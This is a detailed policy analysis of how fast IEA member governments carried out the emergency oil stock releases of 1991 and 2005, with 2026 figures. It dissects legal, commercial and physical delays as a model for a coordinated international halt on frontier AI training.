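# How fast countries carry out IEA emergency oil decisions, and what this suggests about a coordinated AI halt

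## What an IEA collective action is and how its speed can be measured

The International Energy Agency (IEA) is an intergovernmental organisation whose 32 member countries keep emergency stocks of oil. A collective action is a joint decision by these countries to put emergency oil on the market when a war, hurricane or other event has badly disrupted supply. They have taken six: before the Gulf War in 1991, after Hurricanes Katrina and Rita in 2005, during the Libyan civil war in 2011, twice in 2022 after Russia invaded Ukraine, and on 11 March 2026, when war in the Middle East had cut oil exports through the Strait of Hormuz to less than a tenth of their earlier volume. The 2026 action, at 400 million barrels (mb), is by far the largest.

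An AI halt would be an agreement among several states to stop the training of frontier AI models (the most capable of their day) on their territory. People who plan for one look at the IEA record because a halt would also start as a joint decision that each government then had to carry out under its own law. The oil releases are dated examples of countries with quite different legal systems carrying out joint decisions in emergencies.

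### The stock duty and who holds the oil

Industrialised countries founded the IEA in 1974, after the 1973 oil crisis, under a treaty called the Agreement on an International Energy Program. The treaty requires each member to hold oil stocks equal to at least 90 days of its net imports and to be ready to act with the others in a severe supply disruption. According to the IEA's undated overview *Oil security and emergency response*, Canada, Mexico and Norway are exempt from the stock requirement because they export more oil than they import.

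Members can largely choose how they meet the duty. They may hold crude oil or refined products such as diesel, at home or in another country whose government has guaranteed access, and they may count the working stocks that companies keep for ordinary business. A government can therefore meet the 90-day requirement without owning any oil. Nine members, including the United Kingdom, Australia and Sweden, rely wholly on obligated industry stocks, which importers, refiners or wholesalers must hold by law. Ten rely wholly on public stocks, which are either owned by the government itself, as in the United States, or held by a separate stockholding agency, as in Germany. Another twelve, including Japan and France, combine public and obligated stocks. On 11 March 2026 the IEA (2026) put its members' emergency stockpiles at more than 1.2 billion barrels, and counted another 600 million barrels that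 companies held because governments required it.

When supply fails, the IEA's secretariat estimates the size of the loss and the spare production available elsewhere. The Executive Director then consults the Governing Board, the senior energy officials from member countries who make the decision. The IEA (2012) wrote in an information pamphlet that this consultation can finish within 24 hours if necessary; its current overview allows a couple of days. A high price alone is not a ground for action. Each member contributes to a collective action roughly in proportion to its oil consumption.

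No oil moves at that point. In March 2026 the members promised to make their oil available over a timeframe "appropriate to the national circumstances" of each, without setting a common date. A government's next step depends on who owns the oil.

### Releasing public stocks

To release public stocks, a government orders the release, offers the oil by tender or loan, takes bids, signs contracts and delivers the oil. The American process is well documented, and the United States pledged 172.2 mb in 2026, which is large enough to matter by itself. The oil is stored in the Strategic Petroleum Reserve (SPR), a government stockpile of crude in 60 salt caverns along the Gulf Coast.

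The U.S. Code's *Drawdown and sale of petroleum products* bars the Department of Energy from selling that oil unless the President has found that a severe energy supply interruption, or the country's obligations under the international energy program, require it. An IEA decision can give the President a ground for this finding, but the President must still make it.

The Department then publishes a notice of sale that lists the volume, quality and location of the oil, the delivery dates and the guarantees bidders must provide. Under the U.S. Department of Energy's *Price Competitive Sale of Strategic Petroleum Reserve Petroleum; Standard Sales Provisions* (2005), companies may have as few as five days to submit offers. The Department's *Appendix A to Part 625* (2025) says that it selects an "apparently successful offeror" and finalizes the choice with a notice of acceptance. The same appendix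 contains model letters of credit, in which a bank guarantees the buyer's offer and later its payment and performance. Pipeline space, tankers and barges must then be arranged.

The government can also lend the oil. In an exchange, a borrower (usually a refiner) takes SPR crude now and returns it later with some extra barrels as a premium. The Secretary of Energy may authorise exchanges. In a localised disruption, arranging an exchange agreement takes only a few days, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's fact sheet *The Strategic Petroleum Reserve* (2025).

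The Department claims in that fact sheet that SPR oil can reach the market within 13 days of presidential direction, including the time needed to sell or exchange the oil, award contracts and arrange transport. Its 2005 rule allowed longer, requiring deliveries to begin no later than 30 days after the President's direction. Both periods are counted from that direction, so they exclude any delay between the IEA's announcement and the President's decision. If a President signed a week after the announcement and the Department met its 13-day target, the first oil would reach the market on day 20 of the collective action.

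### Lowering the industry obligation

Where companies hold the emergency oil, the government has none to sell. Instead, it orders an obligation cut, which temporarily lowers the stocks companies must hold. The companies then decide what to do with the oil this frees.

Lowering a stockholding requirement allows companies to release oil but does not compel them to. For example, an importer that must by law hold 10 mb and actually holds 11 mb can draw down only 1 mb. If the government lowers the requirement to 8 mb, the importer can draw down 3 mb. It may do so the same afternoon, because the oil is already in its own terminals and it is in contact with buyers. It may also do nothing, if it expects a higher price next month or fears the cost of refilling once the government restores the old requirement.

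In its 2012 pamphlet, the IEA said an advantage of industry stocks is that they are already in the supply chain and so "very rapidly available". The oil is in the supply chain, but that doesn't show whether companies use an obligation cut faster than governments run tenders. The speeds are hard to compare because the two routes leave different kinds of evidence.

### Six dates and the delays between them

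The timeline of a release has six dates. The first is the disruption, the event that removes supply. The second is the IEA announcement, the day the members make their joint decision public, which is day 0. The third is the national legal act, meaning the order, finding, regulation or notice without which no oil may leave the stocks. The fourth is the contract for a sale or loan. For industry stocks, the fourth is instead the permission to hold less, which usually coincides with the legal act. The fifth is first delivery, the day the first oil leaves the country's emergency stocks, and the sixth is completion, the day the last of the pledged volume has left.

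Legal delay is the time from the announcement to the national legal act. Commercial delay is the time then spent finding buyers, taking bids and signing contracts, or waiting for companies to use a cut in their stockholding obligation. Physical delay is the time spent scheduling, pumping and shipping the oil once the legal authority and the contract are in place. Total time is measured in two ways. First-delivery time is the number of days from day 0 to the first oil delivery, and completion time is the number of days from day 0 to the last.

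Neither total includes the time between the disruption and the announcement, which the members needed to reach a decision. This time can be long compared with what follows. The fighting that closed off the Gulf in 2026 began on 28 February, eleven days before the announcement.

An invented example shows why one total is not enough. Countries A and B each pledge 10 million barrels of public crude. A's energy minister can sign the order overnight, but the storage site has only one pipeline, which carries about 91,000 barrels a day. B's law requires a cabinet decision and a published regulation, which take almost three weeks, but its storage site is next to a tanker terminal that can load 500,000 barrels a day.

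| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| IEA announcement | day 0 | day 0 |
| National legal act | day 1 | day 20 |
| Contracts signed | day 8 | day 27 |
| First delivery | day 10 | day 30 |
| Completion | day 120 | day 50 |

Country A makes its first delivery 20 days before country B but finishes 70 days after it. On day 25, B would look slower, but by day 35 it has delivered more oil than A. Commercial delay is seven days in both countries, so it doesn't explain the difference. B starts late because of a legal delay that a better statute would fix. A's late finish has a physical cause, so changing the law wouldn't help.

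In practice, the stages overlap. The American sales rule provides for several notices of sale during one drawdown, each covering a month or two, so buyers may be bidding for a second batch while the first is still being delivered. The three delays can therefore be simply added together only for a single batch of oil. A government can also act before the IEA does. Argus' *IEA to release 400mn bl oil from stocks* (2026) reported that Japan announced an 80 mb release, to start on 16 March, just before the IEA's statement of 11 March. The political part of Japan's delay, counted from the IEA date, was therefore slightly negative.

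### Offered, permitted and delivered

The larger difficulty is that governments report what they have done in ambiguous terms. The IEA's standing phrase, "made available", can cover oil that a government has offered in a tender, oil that companies may sell because of an obligation cut, and oil that has left the tank. Only the last is a delivery. In October 2022 Keisuke Sadamori, then the IEA's director of energy markets and security, told Platts that the vast majority of that year's pledged oil had "effectively been made available" (*IEA's collective oil stock release remains active, no plans for extra release*, 2022). This could be true even if many of the barrels had not been bought, so we can't use it to date the release's completion.

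News reports blur the distinction further. Xinhua's *IEA says total oil stock releases to exceed 400 mln barrels* (2026) gives about 330 mb as "released" by mid-October 2026. A month later, Boursorama's *Les libérations de pétrole provenant des stocks d'urgence de l'AIE devraient s'accélérer* (2026) gives 349 mb as "mis à disposition" (made available), for what is plainly the next reading of the same series. Even actual delivery only means that oil has left the emergency stocks. The U.S. Department of Energy cannot control what a buyer does with SPR crude after delivery, and the buyer may export it.

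The problem is worse for obligated industry stocks, because cutting an obligation leaves no delivery record, such as a notice of sale, a contract with the state or a loading date. An analyst can check whether company stocks fall in the following months, but they also fall when demand rises or a cargo arrives late, and the importer with 11 mb might have sold its spare 1 mb anyway. The date of the order gives the earliest day the extra oil could have moved, but not the latest. Obligated stocks made up 119 of the 426 mb in the country table that the IEA (2026) issued on 19 March 2026, and they were the entire contribution of Italy, Spain, Poland, Türkiye and the United Kingdom.

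Some of the oil that members pledge does not come from stocks. Of the 60 mb in the 2005 action, according to a pamphlet by the IEA (2011), nearly 29 mb came from public stocks and 23 mb from lower industry obligations. Extra crude production accounted for 11 percent of the total and demand restraint (measures to make people use less oil) for 2 percent. In the 2026 table, production increases in Canada and Mexico supply 28 mb. A production increase can at least have a starting date, but demand restraint involves no barrels whose departure could be timed.

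Completion has to be judged against the pledged total, but that total changed. Members announced 400 mb on 11 March 2026. Four days later the volumes in a regional breakdown by the IEA (2026) added up to about 412 mb, and by 19 March the total was 426 mb. In November the IEA expected releases from emergency stocks to reach about 420 mb by the end of February 2027. That is more than the 399 mb that the March table assigned to stocks, but slightly less than the 426 mb total, which includes the Canadian and Mexican production. Xinhua reported that by October some members had released more than they pledged, so a collective surplus can hide shortfalls in other countries.

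Older figures have similar faults. In a pamphlet, the IEA reported that the 2011 action drew 38 mb from public stocks and 22 mb from industry, a public share of 63 percent, but the chart beside those figures shows 56 percent. One figure may describe the plan and the other the outcome, but the IEA doesn't explain the difference in the pamphlet.

Release dates for individual countries are even less complete. The rules are reasonably well known, and the IEA (2007) devoted an annex of its review of members' emergency systems to the legal basis for stockholding and stock releases. But when a collective action starts, some governments name a day, as Japan did, while others send the IEA a plan that the public sees only as part of a regional total. On 15 March 2026 the agency said only that oil from Asia and Oceania would be available immediately and oil from the Americas and Europe from the end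 of the month. On 19 March its table still lacked a split between public and industry stocks for seven countries, including France, Korea and the Netherlands. These seven had pledged about 47 mb in total, but it was not yet public which type of stock they would use or when they would release it.

A government may also release oil slowly on purpose. By the end of July 2026 members had released 300 mb, and the monthly pace had fallen sharply. Oil & Gas Journal's *IEA: Emergency reserve withdrawals slow* attributed the drop in Asia and Oceania to better crude supply in Japan and Korea, and the IEA expected the timing of the remaining 100-plus mb to depend on market developments. If a government holds oil back because refiners no longer need it, its completion time is long even though no legal, commercial or physical obstacle delayed it. First-delivery time is less affected, since a government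 that has just promised oil in an emergency has little reason to delay the first cargo. It is therefore the better guide to how fast a state can act, at least for public stocks.

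## The treaty's timetable and the first test in 1991

The IEA's founders wrote deadlines for emergency action into their 1974 treaty. Chapter IV of the amended text, the *Agreement on an International Energy Program* (2022), requires governments to act within about three weeks of the agency's staff reporting a large enough loss of oil. For their first collective action, during the Gulf War of 1991, the members followed a looser procedure instead. They acted quickly largely because they had spent the previous five months preparing.

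### The loss that starts the clock

Chapter IV of the treaty applies when members lose, or can reasonably expect to lose, oil supplies equal to a set share of their average daily consumption over four recent quarters. If the group loses 7 percent, every member must cut its consumption by 7 percent, and the members divide the available oil by a formula. If the group loses 12 percent, the required cut rises to 10 percent. If a single country loses more than 7 percent, it bears the first 7 percent itself and the others make up the rest.

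These measures ration oil among countries, which is more drastic than a stock release. A member with more oil than its entitlement must pass the surplus to the others. The formula also assigns each member a share of the shortfall to cover from its emergency reserves.

The Secretariat, the IEA's permanent staff, makes a formal "finding" when the loss of oil supply reaches a threshold. This takes judgement, according to Richard Scott's official IEA history (1994), because the staff know normal supply from monthly statistics but have to estimate disrupted supply from company forecasts and from what governments, diplomats and the industry tell them. In 1980 the Executive Director, Ulf Lantzke, narrowed the cases that count by excluding strikes, ordinary market swings and losses that will soon end. Embargoes, wars and major natural disasters qualify.

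The treaty sets no time limit for reaching a finding. If the staff hesitate, any member can request a finding. If 72 hours then pass without one, that member can take the matter to the Management Committee, made up of senior officials from every member, and from there to the Governing Board. The Board must meet within nine days of the original request and can activate the measures by majority vote.

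### Twenty-three days at most

Once the Secretariat has reported a finding, Article 19 limits every later step.

| Step | Time allowed | Latest day after the finding |
|---|---|---|
| Management Committee meets to check the data | 48 hours | 2 |
| Committee reports to the Governing Board | 48 hours | 4 |
| Governing Board meets | 48 hours | 6 |
| Board's time to stop or change the measures runs out | 48 hours | 8 |
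| Members implement the measures | 15 days | 23 |

The IEA history gives a worst case of 24 days but doesn't show the calculation. The figure may include the day of the finding itself. Members can move faster, because the Board may set a different time limit, and Article 22 allows it to adopt other emergency measures at any time by unanimous vote.

The measures can take effect without the Board's approval. If the Board cannot agree or does not act within its 48 hours, the measures count as confirmed under the treaty and the 15 days begin. Stopping them takes a special majority. Under the current voting table, which covers 30 countries, at least 23 must vote to stop the measures, and they must hold 60 percent of the combined votes (a total that gives extra weight to large oil consumers). Any eight countries, however small, can therefore keep the measures in place. The United States has 45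 of the 190 combined votes and cannot stop the measures alone. When only one country has lost its oil, 27 countries must agree before the Board can refuse to help it.

Scott traces this reversed default to the oil crisis of 1973–74. The industrialised countries could then respond together only through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which needed unanimity, so a single opponent could block a joint response. The IEA's founders wanted officials to start the process on technical grounds and left governments a chance to stop it.

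A government can meet the 15-day deadline only if it has the legal power to act. Article 66 therefore obliges each member to take "the necessary measures, including any necessary legislative measures" to carry out the treaty and the Board's decisions. The article sets no deadline, but few parliaments could pass a law within 15 days, so in practice a government has to obtain its powers before the emergency. Article 5 is more explicit about cuts in consumption, and requires each member to have a programme for them ready at all times.

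The treaty sets no formal penalty for a member that fails to act. But it bases each country's oil entitlement on the assumption that the country has met its duties to hold stocks and restrain consumption, so a government that neglected those duties would gain no extra oil.

### The looser procedure

The supply disruption of 1979–81 convinced members that a loss below 7 percent could also push up prices and damage their economies. In December 1981 the Governing Board decided that in such cases members would consult promptly and the Board would have to meet. In July 1984 it added the Coordinated Emergency Response Measures (CERM), a procedure for agreeing on stock releases and other steps in a disruption of any size.

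Under CERM, the Board's chairman calls a meeting if he judges that the world has suffered or is about to suffer a significant net loss of oil. The members compare their stocks, decide how much oil would help and for how long, and try to reach a consensus on what each country will do "by national decision". One country may release stocks while another restrains demand.

This flexibility suited governments with different kinds of stocks and let them respond to a modest loss without compulsory cuts in consumption or dividing up each other's oil. According to the legal commentary site Jus Cogens, the new procedure arose because of the treaty's "rigid, inflexible triggers", and members used it again after Hurricane Katrina in 2005.

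CERM gave up the treaty's automatic start. It takes effect only if governments make a political decision, and Scott acknowledges that it therefore lacks the treaty's "fail-safe" feature. He argues that the loss is softened because every member has committed itself to do something in a disruption and the treaty's own measures remain available for the worst cases. Neither replaces the treaty's deadlines. The 1984 decision requires the Board to meet "promptly", so a maximum number of days can't be calculated.

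In February 1995 the Board left the treaty unchanged but agreed, as a matter of policy, that even when a loss passed the 7 percent threshold for compulsory sharing, it would normally try stock releases and demand restraint first. Compulsory sharing, with its 23-day timetable, has been a last resort since then.

The IEA's figures for consultation, 24 hours in 2012 and a couple of days now, refer to this flexible kind of action. The most recent case fits both figures. Member governments held an extraordinary meeting on 10 March 2026, and the IEA announced their decision the next day.

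However, the 24 hours begin only when the Executive Director consults the members, and they end before any government has acted. In 2026, the announcement came eleven days after fighting broke out, and ten of those days passed before the members met. The claim is credible about how fast officials can respond once consulted, but it leaves out how long the consultation may take to begin.

### Five months of preparation

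Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, and four days later the United Nations Security Council banned imports of oil from both countries. The market lost 4.3 mb/d, and about two-thirds of that, some 2.9 mb/d, directly affected IEA countries. The Los Angeles Times' *Oil Demand Off in '90; Supply Plan Established* (1991) put the West's consumption at 38.1 mb/d, which would make the IEA countries' loss about 7.5 percent, just above the treaty's threshold. But the Secretariat's calculation subtracts whatever other producers can add, and Saudi Arabia, Venezuela and others could add a great deal. On 9 August the Governing Board concluded that supplies were sufficient and no emergency response was needed.

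The IEA used the following months to prepare. A companion volume of IEA documents lists four sets of conclusions and recommendations on the Gulf between 9 August and 31 October. At the end of September the Board asked each member to make all the necessary decisions on a standby basis, so that its authorities could release stocks or restrain demand immediately. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations Asked to Prepare Oil Reserves* (1990), the Board called the situation "manageable but not comfortable". In December the Board noted that every member had completed these preparations.

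Even collecting data involved a legal step. On 9 August the IEA asked the US government to let American oil companies share confidential supply figures without breaking antitrust law. The government agreed eight days later, under a statute that was due to expire at the end of September and that Congress renewed. European companies needed no new approval because the European Commission had granted them an exemption in 1983.

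The Security Council gave Iraq until 15 January 1991 to leave Kuwait. On 11 January the Governing Board adopted a contingency plan to provide 2.5 mb/d if fighting broke out. All 21 members took part, as did Finland, France and Iceland, which did not then belong to the IEA. About four-fifths of the volume was to come from stocks and most of the rest from demand restraint. The United States promised 1.125 mb/d, Japan 0.35 mb/d and Germany 0.187 mb/d. Spain, Sweden and Turkey offered no stocks and relied on lower consumption or switching to other fuels.

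The Board let the Executive Director, Helga Steeg, decide when the plan would start. She only had to consult the governments and then notify them. They had to start supplying the extra oil and making the savings within 15 days of her notice. Article 19 sets the same period, although the plan worked like a CERM response without being called one. Members using the looser procedure can evidently bind themselves to a common deadline, but they have to write one into each plan, and they did not do so in March 2026.

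### Activation and delivery

The air campaign against Iraq began on 17 January. Steeg activated the plan the same day after a long round of telephone calls, so the first extra oil was due by 1 February. In Washington, President George H. W. Bush had authorised a drawdown of the Strategic Petroleum Reserve on the evening of 16 January. The White House statement said that he had made the required finding and that the order followed the plan of 11 January (White House, 1991). The Energy Secretary, John Wakeham, told the British Parliament on 18 January that the United Kingdom's 120,000 barrels a day would come from company stocks (Hansard, 1991).

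How long this took depends on which day counts as day 0. The IEA made its plan public on 11 January, so on the measure used for later releases, the American order came on day 5 and the deadline fell on day 21. But the plan was conditional until Steeg's notice on the 17th. The American order came at the same time as that notice or slightly before it, so by this count there was no legal delay in the United States. The later date is fairer for judging how fast governments reacted, because they had nothing to carry out before the fighting began.

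On 28 January, the eleventh day after activation, the Board heard that members "had taken or were in the process of taking all necessary actions". Some governments were evidently still at work, seven weeks after the Board had recorded that all the necessary decisions were in place. They may have been taking steps that no one can complete in advance, such as taking bids, but this is still a reason to be somewhat cautious when a government reports that it is ready.

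Peter Huggins, a senior IEA official whom Scott quotes, later described what the three largest participants did. The United States offered more than 4 million tons of crude by tender, roughly 30 mb, and buyers took about half. The German stockholding agency offered its member companies 650,000 tons of refined products, and they also took about half. Japan lowered its companies' obligation by four days' worth of imports, which freed 1.4 million tons, or about 10 mb. Huggins did not say how much of that the companies sold, and he gave no delivery dates for any of the three countries, so his account does not show how soon the first oil was delivered.

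Demand was probably weak because refiners had little reason to bid for emergency crude when ordinary crude was plentiful and getting cheaper. Oil & Gas Journal's *Oil Prices Log Record Plunge Despite War Start* reported that traders in Tokyo pushed American crude futures to $40 a barrel on news of war. Soon afterwards, once it was clear that the air strikes had succeeded and Iraq had barely retaliated, the price in New York was close to $20.

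Huggins argued that the volume on offer mattered because it reassured the market. He was partly right. The IEA's own expert group credited the plan with a "significant calming effect" on prices, but it attributed the "decisive" effect to the allies' early military advantage. Traders learned of both on the same day, so the fall in prices does not show how much the plan contributed. The take-up figures show that a government can meet its deadline for offering oil and still deliver only half of it, which matters when measuring speed. The Board ended the plan on 6 March, less than a week after the fighting stopped.

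### What agreeing in advance saved

If the members had waited for war and then used the treaty's procedure, they could have spent up to eight days on meetings before the 15-day period began. In 1991 they needed a day of telephone calls, so they saved at most about a week on the joint decision. A CERM consultation has no time limit, so one that started without any preparation might have taken more or less than eight days.

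The time saved inside each country was probably greater, though it is harder to date. By 17 January every government knew its share and had decided whether to meet it from stocks or by reducing demand. Ministers and their lawyers had had since September to find out which orders they would need. Bush could sign the American order within hours of the outbreak of war because his officials had already settled the US quota and knew the IEA would act. This preparation is the part of the 1991 record most relevant to an AI halt, because states could also settle their national measures before the event that triggers them.

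Agreeing in advance did not shorten the 15 days, and the Department of Energy still had to find buyers for its crude. The agreement also committed members to a volume before they knew how much oil they would lose because of the war. The Board tried to limit that risk by promising to review the plan within ten days of activation. It met a day late and left the 2.5 mb/d in place, although the feared loss of further Gulf supplies had not occurred.

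Critics at the time were more concerned with the months before the plan. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, asked in *International Energy Agency* whether an early stock release would have softened the economic damage from high prices. The average price that members paid for imported oil rose from about $16 a barrel in July 1990 to $34 in October. Oil & Gas Journal's *What IEA Has Told the Oil Market* (1991) complained that until the end of 1990 the agency had seemed likely to do nothing but hold meetings. The IEA answered that stocks exist to replace missing oil and that there was no physical shortage.

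The activation came 168 days after the invasion, and governments then had 15 days to act. The members waited because they had decided that they did not yet need the oil, and legal work, tenders and pipelines had little to do with the delay. They could use the time to prepare because the Security Council had given them a date on which war might begin.

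## 2005: Hurricane Katrina

IEA members had no known date to prepare for before their second collective action. Hurricane Katrina came ashore near New Orleans on Monday 29 August 2005, and the IEA announced a release of 60 million barrels on the evening of Friday 2 September. By Wednesday 7 September, the United States and Japan had taken the necessary legal steps. But the American sale, which offered 30 million barrels, delivered its first oil only on 26 September, and buyers took just 11 million barrels.

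| Date | Day | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 29 August 2005 | −4 | Katrina comes ashore; refiners start asking for SPR loans |
| 31 August | −2 | US Energy Secretary announces loans |
| 2 September | 0 | IEA announcement; President's finding; first loan oil leaves (or on day 1) |
| 6 September | 4 | US notice of sale; Japan announces its obligation cut |
| 7 September | 5 | Japan's cut takes effect |
| 9 September | 7 | US bids close |
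| 14 September | 12 | US announces the sale of 11 mb |
| 15 September | 13 | Governing Board reviews the action |
| 24 September | 22 | Hurricane Rita comes ashore |
| 26 September | 24 | First oil from the US sale leaves |
| 27 September | 25 | IEA gives 42–45 mb as released |
| 2 October | 30 | Initial 30 days end |
| 22 December | 111 | IEA's formal end of the action |
| 4 January 2006 | 124 | Last delivery from the US sale; Japan's cut ends |

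### Four days to a decision

In its notice of 2 September, the IEA put the losses at 1.5 mb/d of crude production and 2 mb/d of refining capacity. All 26 members agreed to supply a combined 2 mb/d for an initial 30 days, and Claude Mandil, then the Executive Director, announced the decision at 19:00 Paris time. The IEA expected petrol to be the most useful contribution. The Governing Board was to review the results after two weeks.

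IEA members had taken 168 days to make the same decision after Iraq invaded Kuwait. This time the United States, the largest member, had lost the oil. Frost (2005), in *IEA leaves emergency oil release unchanged*, reported for the Associated Press that the agency was responding to a request from Washington. The loss was also harder to make up by waiting. In 1990 Saudi Arabia could replace missing crude by pumping more, but pumping more crude could not replace the fuel that a flooded refinery would have made.

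A few days later the IEA published the planned contributions, which had grown slightly to 2.1 mb/d. Stocks were to supply 94 percent, with 3 percent each from demand restraint and extra production. North America offered 52 percent of the total, Europe 30 percent and the Pacific members 18 percent. According to Jus Cogens (2005), the United States' share under the usual consumption formula was 44.2 percent and Japan's was 12.2 percent. The American offer of 30 mb was therefore about 3.5 mb more than a 44.2 percent share of 60 mb.

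### The American loans

Refiners were already borrowing oil before the IEA acted. The U.S. Department of Energy's Inspector General found in *The Department of Energy's Use of the Strategic Petroleum Reserve* (2006) that requests started to arrive on the day of landfall. The Department approved the first within 24 hours, and on 31 August Energy Secretary Samuel Bodman announced that refineries cut off from their normal supply could borrow SPR crude. By 2 September the Department had approved three requests for 8.5 mb, according to the Congressional Research Service (2005).

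The auditor dated the first delivery to 2 September, while the U.S. Department of Energy's *History of SPR Releases* dates it to 3 September. In *President Bush Directs Energy Secretary to Draw Down Strategic Petroleum Reserve* (2005), the department claimed that it had oil on its way within 48 hours of receiving requests. This claim doesn't fit the first request, which took at least four days, but it may well be right for later ones.

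Four days is still impressive, given that the reserve's staff had evacuated their New Orleans headquarters and the backup computer site, only 55 miles away in Mississippi, had lost its communications in the same storm. The hurricanes displaced almost 700 employees.

Loans could move this fast because they didn't need a presidential finding or a search for buyers. Each loan met a particular refinery's request for a particular kind of crude. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Strategic Petroleum Reserve Hurricane Katrina Exchange Contracts* (2005) lists six borrowers with contracts for a total of 13.2 mb, including 6 mb for ExxonMobil. The contracts set only an upper limit, and the companies chose how much to take and when. They took 9.8 mb, in batches that continued through October.

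It is debatable whether these loans count as part of the collective action. If they do, the first-delivery time for the United States was zero or one days. But the Department began them as a domestic measure and would presumably have made them without the IEA. The American response to the joint decision was the sale. The loans do show how soon crude can leave the caverns when an official already has the legal power and a refiner is waiting for the oil.

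### The American sale

President George W. Bush made the required finding on 2 September, the day of the IEA announcement. His *Memorandum for the Secretary of Energy and Secretary of Homeland Security* (Bush, 2005) ordered the drawdown and said it would let the country meet its international obligations. The full text (White House, 2005) gives three grounds for the finding: an emergency had cut supply significantly, it had caused a severe rise in petroleum prices, and the rise was likely to harm the national economy. The IEA does not treat a high price as a reason to act, but American law requires a severe price rise for this kind of finding. A President facing a shortage without a price shock would have to rely on the country's international obligations instead.

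Officials had already dealt with two other possible legal obstacles, so there was no legal delay on the American side. The U.S. Department of Energy (2005) had put revised sales rules into effect on 7 July, eight weeks before it needed them. The Department of Homeland Security had waived the law that reserves shipping between American ports for American vessels, and Bush told it to keep the waiver in place for SPR oil.

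The sale nevertheless took 24 days to deliver its first barrel, four days longer than in 1991.

| Stage of the US sale | Days in 1991 | Days in 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| President's order to notice of sale | 1 | 4 |
| Notice of sale to bids | 11 | 3 |
| Bids to announcement of winners | 2 | 5 |
| Announcement to first delivery | 6 | 12 |
| Total | 20 | 24 |

In 1991 the Department had the notice ready and issued it within 12 hours of the President's order. Even so, the first American crude moved on 5 February, four days after the deadline in that year's IEA plan. In 2005 Bush signed the order on the Friday before Labor Day, a public holiday, and the Department issued the notice the following Tuesday. Bidding still closed seven days after the President's order, compared with twelve in 1991, because the Department took bids online for the first time and gave companies three days to submit them.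 It announced the winners on 14 September, two days earlier than the Congressional Research Service (2005) had expected.

The first delivery, from the Bryan Mound storage site in Texas, came twelve days after the announcement of winners. Hurricane Rita came ashore on 24 September, ten days after the announcement, so it can explain only the end of this wait. According to the U.S. Department of Energy, buyers arranged the deliveries in batches, so part of the delay probably reflects when they wanted the oil. The sale took 24 days, compared with the 13 that the Department now claims to need after a President's direction.

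Rita did far more to delay the last delivery. The Department had expected to finish in October, but the storm damaged refineries, terminals and pipelines, and buyers could not collect their crude. The final delivery was on 4 January 2006, day 124. The U.S. Department of Energy's *U.S. Strategic Petroleum Reserve Hurricane Katrina Drawdown and Sale* (2005) lists contracts in which buyers of 9.5 of the 11 mb chose the same delivery point, the Sun marine terminal. This may be one reason a single storm could delay so much oil.

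### Japan and the other members

Mandil made his announcement at two o'clock on Saturday morning, Tokyo time. Later that day Japanese officials said that the country's share would come from company stocks. They would decide the timing "in view of similar moves by other IEA members", according to The Japan Times' *Japan taps oil stockpile to help cut global price* (2005). On Monday 5 September a vice-minister, Hideji Sugiyama, promised details as soon as possible. The minister, Shoichi Nakagawa, announced them on Tuesday, and on Wednesday the government lowered the required minimum stock for 66 companies from 70 days' worth to 67.

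Japan's legal delay was therefore five days, including a weekend. The officials' remark about other members shows that a government may also hold back until it sees others move. Waiting for others cannot have delayed Japan by more than a day or two. The temptation to wait could be much stronger in an AI halt, since each state would want to know that its rivals had stopped.

The date of the first Japanese release is less certain. The government had asked the companies to release 7.3 mb over 30 days, a volume that Neftegaz.ru's *Japan To Release 7.3m Barrrels To Ease Demand* also gives. Around 12 September, roughly day 10, Sugiyama praised the industry's response. He was vice-minister at the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which sets the stock requirement. The Japan Times' *METI praises industry for freeing up oil* (2005) quotes him as saying he had seen "news reports of the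 industry's efforts to release oil stocks". If he was relying on the press, the ministry may not have had its own delivery figures.

Japan also kept the lower requirement for 119 days, although the request covered only 30 days. In early December, The Japan Times' *Japan to keep releasing oil from reserves via IEA* (2005) reported that officials thought a shortage was less likely but noted that the IEA was still prepared to seek further releases. According to The Japan Times' *Hurricane triggered oil reserve release to end* (2005), the government restored the old level from 4 January, after the IEA had declared the action over.

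The IEA's announcements don't include the dates on which the other 24 members signed orders or first released oil. They report Europe's contribution as a regional total and include South Korea's share in the Pacific total. Oil & Gas Journal's *Energy prices rebound; IEA releases crude* reports that the German and Spanish governments had expressed support for an American request for petrol, but that support doesn't establish when they released any oil. The dates for the United States and Japan cover 56 percent of the volume owed, but only two of the 26 legal systems.

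### Why 19 mb found no buyer

The United States offered 15 mb of sweet (low-sulphur) crude and 15 mb of sour (higher-sulphur) crude, which is harder to refine. Seven companies bid for 19.2 mb. The Department accepted offers from five of them for 11 mb, at an average of about $64 a barrel, leaving 19 mb unsold.

| | Offered (mb) | Bid for (mb) | Sold (mb) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweet crude | 15.0 | 14.8 | 10.8 |
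| Sour crude | 15.0 | 4.4 | 0.2 |
| Total | 30.0 | 19.2 | 11.0 |

Nobody bid for 10.8 mb, nearly all of it sour crude, and the Department rejected the bids for the remaining 8.2 mb. The lowest price it accepted for sweet crude was $62.25 a barrel, and the highest it refused was $61.50. For sour crude, it accepted $59.76 and refused $59.09. The Department seems to have set a minimum price for each grade, as in 1991, when it sold only to companies that offered at least about 97.5 percent of the market benchmark. The government could have released the 8.2 mb by accepting a few dollars less per barrel, but it chose to protect the taxpayer rather than sell more oil.

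Demand for crude was weak because Katrina had shut 2 mb/d of refining capacity, while the Gulf's production had fallen by only 1.5 mb/d. On those figures, the country had more crude than it could process. The estimate is rough because it ignores the closed import terminals and the refineries that could run but had lost their usual supplier. Those refineries could borrow from the SPR, and the Department had approved more than 12 mb of loans by the time bids closed, so few companies still had an urgent need to buy.

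By mid-September the American government was no longer pressing for more oil either. Reuters (2005) reported that the United States had made clear on 14 September, the day before the Governing Board's review, that it had enough fuel to recover. The Board kept the 60 mb offer but did not extend it. At its next review, around the end of the 30 days, the IEA agreed to leave the volumes "not yet taken up" on the market. The SPR sale stayed at 11 mb despite this extension. Demand was much stronger in 2011, when the Department sold its whole offer.

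### European petrol

American drivers were short of petrol, but the SPR held crude, which only working refineries could use. The IEA had asked mainly for petrol on the day of the announcement, but Frost noted that petrol made up less than a fifth of what members offered. Of the 369,000 barrels a day of petrol in the plan, 317,000 came from Europe, where many governments kept refined products in their emergency stocks.

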